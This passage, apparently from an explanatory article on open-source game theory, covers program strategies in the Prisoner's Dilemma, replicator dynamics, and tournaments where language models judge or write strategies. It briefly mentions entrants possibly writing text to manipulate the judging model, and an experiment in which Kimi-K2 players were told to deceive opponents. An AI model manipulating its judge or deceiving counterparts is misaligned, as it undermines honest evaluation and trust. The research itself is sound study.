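| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.63 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1* | 2 | 0.00 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.38 |
| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1* | 2 | 0.88 |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3* | 0 | 3* | 2 | 3 | 1.88 |
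| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.88 |

The starred scores depend on the open question about proof lengths, because DBot and EBot both test how DupocBot treats DefectBot. The table assumes that the short proofs DupocBot would need don't exist. If those proofs exist, DupocBot and DBot cooperate with each other and score 2 each, as do DupocBot and EBot.

### DBot's test

DBot has the lowest average because of how it chooses its moves:

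```
DBot(opponent's code):
    run the opponent's code with DefectBot's code as its input
    if the result is "cooperate":
        return defect
    else:
        return cooperate
```

DBot uses PrudentBot's third-party test, defecting against programs that cooperate with DefectBot, but it doesn't check how the opponent treats DBot itself. CooperateBot fails the test because it cooperates with everyone, so DBot exploits it. DefectBot passes because it defects against other DefectBots, so DBot cooperates with it and scores −1. Because DBot cooperates with DefectBot, it fails its own test, and two DBots defect against each other.

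DBot cooperates with six of the eight programs, but only CupodBot cooperates in return. DBot can't easily add PrudentBot's other check by simulation, because two DBots would then simulate each other forever.

TitForTatBot has a similar weakness, because it checks only whether its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. OBot does, so TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot, which defects. The bots' tests can also conflict. EBot exploits CooperateBot and passes DBot's test, but it fails TitForTatBot's. TitForTatBot passes EBot's test, so EBot cooperates while TitForTatBot defects, and EBot scores −1.

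### How the population changes

Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which programs meet at random and those that score above the population's average become more common. If a program makes up a share x of the population, its share changes at the rate

dx/dt = x × (the program's average score − the population's average score)

Suppose all eight programs start with a share of 12.5%. The population's average score is 1.03 and DupocBot's is 1.88, so DupocBot's share initially grows by 0.125 × 0.85, or about 10.5 percentage points per unit of time. DBot's average is 0, so its share initially shrinks by about 13 points per unit of time. TitForTatBot and OBot also grow at first, while the other four programs decline. The averages change as the population changes, so a program can do well early and still die out.

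The researchers drew 1,000 starting populations at random, with every possible mix equally likely. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation. CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot all survived in 955 of them. Only DupocBot and TitForTatBot survived in 30, only DupocBot in 8, and only CooperateBot and DupocBot in 7. DupocBot's final share was never below 15%.

### Three groups of equilibria

The researchers also calculated every equilibrium in which players may choose among the eight programs at random. The equilibria fall into three groups, in which the probability of mutual cooperation is 1, 11/18 and 0.

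The full-defection equilibria can include some OBots alongside DefectBots, as long as OBots are at most a third of the population. With more of them, CooperateBot would gain enough against OBots to offset its losses to DefectBots. DupocBot can gradually take over such a population, since it scores 0 against DefectBot and OBot and 2 against its own copies.

In the fully cooperative equilibria, players use only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot. Each earns 2 in every match, so no other program may average more than 2 against the mix. This sets two limits:

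1. DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against the other two, so CooperateBot can make up at most 2/3 of the mix.
2. OBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against DupocBot. Twice CooperateBot's share plus three times TitForTatBot's can therefore be at most 2.

If CooperateBot has its maximum weight of 2/3, TitForTatBot can have at most 2/9, which leaves 1/9 for DupocBot. No other mix within these limits leaves DupocBot with less, so every fully cooperative equilibrium gives it a weight of at least 1/9. DupocBot is the only program that appears in all of these equilibria.

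The partly cooperative group has only one equilibrium, a mix of one half CooperateBot, one third OBot and one sixth EBot, in which each program's average payoff is 1.5. EBot exploits CooperateBot, OBot exploits EBot, and CooperateBot and OBot cooperate with each other. None of the simulated populations ended at this equilibrium.

### When cooperating with DefectBot paid

Like TrollBot, OBot rewards cooperation with DefectBot, but it also requires cooperation with CooperateBot. DBot and EBot punish cooperation with DefectBot. The eight programs therefore include both kinds of third-party test that matter when deciding whether to cooperate with DefectBot.

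A hypothetical version of CooperateBot that defects only against DefectBot would average 1.38 points per match when all eight programs are equally common, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary CooperateBot. It would score 1 point more against DefectBot, 3 more against each of DBot and EBot, and 3 fewer against OBot, for a net gain of 4 points over eight matches.

In the partly cooperative equilibrium, the result is reversed. There are two OBots for every EBot and no DefectBots, so CooperateBot averages 1.5 and the version that defects against DefectBot averages only 1. A policy of cooperating with DefectBot does better here because it loses no points when there are no DefectBots, and more programs reward it than punish it. But OBot, which rewards this policy, died out in every simulated population.

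### Why CooperateBot survives beside DupocBot

CooperateBot was still present in 962 of the 1,000 final populations, even though DefectBot, DBot and EBot all exploit it. Once those programs have died out, CooperateBot earns 2 from every opponent, just as DupocBot and TitForTatBot do, so replicator dynamics doesn't favour any of the three over the others.

The effect of adding a few DefectBots to a population depends on how many CooperateBots it contains. If all the other programs are CooperateBots, DefectBot always averages 1 point more than they do, so it takes over.

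If the population is 80% CooperateBot and 20% DupocBot, the first DefectBots average 2.4 and the others about 2, so DefectBot spreads at first. But CooperateBot scores −1 against each DefectBot and DupocBot scores 0, so the ratio of DupocBots to CooperateBots rises. Once there is more than one DupocBot for every two CooperateBots, DefectBot scores less than DupocBot and starts to decline relative to it. The population eventually returns to full cooperation, with fewer CooperateBots than before.

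The populations in the experiment had already settled at mixes where DefectBot could not spread. But replicator dynamics leaves out chance. In a real population, CooperateBot's share could drift above 2/3 while no DefectBots were present, and the next DefectBot to arrive would do well. A population of only TitForTatBots has the same problem with OBot. None of the other seven programs can earn more than DupocBot in a population of DupocBots.

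### Targeting DupocBot

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other sets of programs. When they removed CupodBot, every population still reached full cooperation. They then added two programs to the original eight. CupodTrollBot defects only against CupodBot's exact text, and DupocTrollBot defects only against DupocBot's. With all ten programs, 97.5% of the starting populations reached full cooperation.

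DupocTrollBot causes the difference because it gives DefectBot 3 points and DupocBot none. This can make DupocBot very rare in a population of DefectBots and OBots, where it scores only against its own copies. If its share is x, it scores about 2x on average, so its share grows by about 2x² per unit of time. At a share of one in a million, DupocBot would need about half a million units of time to become common again. In 23 populations, defection was still universal after a billion units.

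All populations reached full cooperation again when the researchers added two more programs. One of these, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. It makes the same moves as DupocBot against all eight original programs, but DupocTrollBot cooperates with it because DupocTrollBot targets only DupocBot's exact text.

The researchers also ran the original eight programs under the opposite assumption about the starred matches, so that DupocBot cooperates with DBot and EBot. In these runs, 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation. The other 41 were still at full defection after a billion units of time. This assumption also adds two partly cooperative equilibria, but no population reached either.

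These percentages come from random starting mixes of a few chosen programs, so they do not estimate how often cooperation would evolve among programs people actually write.

### When programs know less about each other

So far, each program has been given the exact identity of its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues also tested what happens when a program is given only a list of possible opponents, with a probability for each. The program then cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, a threshold the researchers call its caution.

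For example, suppose a program would cooperate with DupocBot but not with DefectBot, and it believes its opponent is DupocBot with 70% probability and DefectBot with 30%. The program cooperates if its caution is 0.6 and defects if its caution is 0.8. DupocBot can now be exploited under these rules, because its actual opponent may be one of the less likely ones.

The researchers measured transparency by how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity this information removes. At 0 it reveals nothing about the opponent, and at 1 it identifies the opponent exactly. In between, it may not distinguish similar programs. They tried two measures of similarity, one based on the programs' moves and the other on the structure of their code. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

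| Caution | Programs with similar moves look alike | Programs with similar code look alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and programs confused by their moves, at a transparency of 0.47 every equilibrium is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always end in mutual defection. In three narrow ranges they never settle, and both players cooperate in about 20% of matches.

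Cooperation fails when a designer can switch to defection without the opponent noticing. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move, equilibria without randomness produce only the outcomes they produce in the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing a program on sample opponents has the same limitation, since its designer can make it behave well in the tests and defect in any match it can distinguish from a test.

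Greater transparency may not always help. Under the opposite assumption about the starred matches, cooperation at high caution levels can be an equilibrium at low transparency, stop being one as transparency rises, and become one again as it rises further. The researchers haven't proved a general rule, and the exact thresholds depend on their choice of eight programs.

### Strategies in plain language

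Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude, allow another kind of transparency. Players can write their strategies in ordinary language and have a model work out what each strategy would do. The forum post *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* invited people to enter such a tournament. A commenter worried that entrants would write text to manipulate the model instead of describing a strategy. The reply was that a manual review rejects clear attempts, and that writing programs to analyse other programs had proved too difficult.

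Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, reports a tournament of nine such strategies. In each round, one player is the dictator and either takes all 60 units of a resource or shares them equally with the other player. Every pair plays twice with the roles reversed, and the two rounds together have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. A single round is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the recipient makes no move. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so by sharing, the dictator loses 0.68 points and the recipient gains 3.43, about five times as much.

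Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided what each dictator would do. The table shows the results, including how each strategy treated Generous, which always shares, and Selfish, which always takes.

| Strategy | Shares with | Towards Generous | Towards Selfish | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Strategies that would share with it | Shares | Takes | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperative strategies that are not too generous | Takes | Takes | 59.01 |
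| Chivalry | Strategies that would share with an unconditional cooperator | Shares | Takes | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Strategies that follow norms of reciprocal cooperation | Takes | Takes | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Strategies that seem cooperative or kind | Shares | Takes | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Strategies whose copies would cooperate with each other | Shares | Takes | 55.62 |
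| Intelligence | Strategies whose decisions depend on the recipient | Takes | Takes | 52.86 |
| Generous | Everyone | Shares | Shares | 48.08 |
| Selfish | No one | Takes | Takes | 40.43 |

Only Generous shared with Selfish, and four strategies took from Generous. Cooperation coalition did so to punish Generous for sharing with Selfish. Chivalry, which uses the same test as TitForTatBot, punishes strategies that take from Generous. Chivalry and Cooperation coalition therefore take from each other, although both are designed to share with reciprocators. As a result, Cooperation coalition lost first place. It saved 3.38 points by sharing with five fewer strategies than Mirror, but lost the 3.43 points that Chivalry would have given it.

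By the same arithmetic, a program gains by exploiting Generous only if there are more than five copies of Generous for each copy of Chivalry. Glass also modelled a population in which authors strongly favour high-scoring strategies. About 80% of random starting mixes settled on equal shares of Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, with Generous almost extinct. In the other 20%, Generous survived with a 17% share, protected by Chivalry. Selfish almost disappeared in both cases. Whether an unconditional cooperator survives can thus depend on how many other programs punish its exploiters.

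Glass tested whether someone who cares about other players should submit Generous. The test assumed that a group of authors who care only about everyone's total payoff all submit the same strategy, and that other authors adapt to it. Generous ranked eighth of the nine choices, ahead of only Selfish, because some of the other authors responded by exploiting it. Cooperation coalition ranked first, with Chivalry and Mirror just behind. This is some evidence that even an altruistic designer shouldn't share with a known defector, though the result depends on which other strategies are available.

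The results also depend on the language model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. All the disagreements were about how strategies treat third parties. When two copies of Mirror meet, their rule allows either mutual sharing or mutual taking, as with two copying programs. The models returned mutual sharing.

### Programs written by language models

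Language models can also write and analyse code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies from the Axelrod-Python collection and asked whether each would cooperate throughout a ten-round match against CooperateBot. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and comments, and 84% when they also replaced the other names in the code with meaningless text. Models made more mistakes with strategies that use randomness. At these error rates, a player would misjudge roughly one opponent in eight, though newer models would probably do better.

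In another experiment, pairs of players based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They rewrote their programs over ten stages, after seeing the opponent's previous code and all earlier results. The programs could also read the opponent's current code during a match. The researchers told some players to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive the opponent when doing so helped.

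The players told to deceive tried to exploit opponents most often but didn't score much more than their opponents. Programs read the opponent's code most at the first stage and later relied mainly on past moves, often using simple variants of Tit for Tat. When the researchers applied replicator dynamics to the average scores, a population of cooperative players was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. The players faced only each other, so it is unclear how they would have treated a DefectBot.

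Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar code, a looser version of CliqueBot's rule. Two separately written programs played 20 rounds, and the researchers repeated this ten times. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of all moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The looser rule looks much more robust than CliqueBot's, but the instructions also recommended cooperating in the first round and suggested Tit for Tat as a fallback. The programs may therefore have been responding to their opponents' past moves rather than to similar code.
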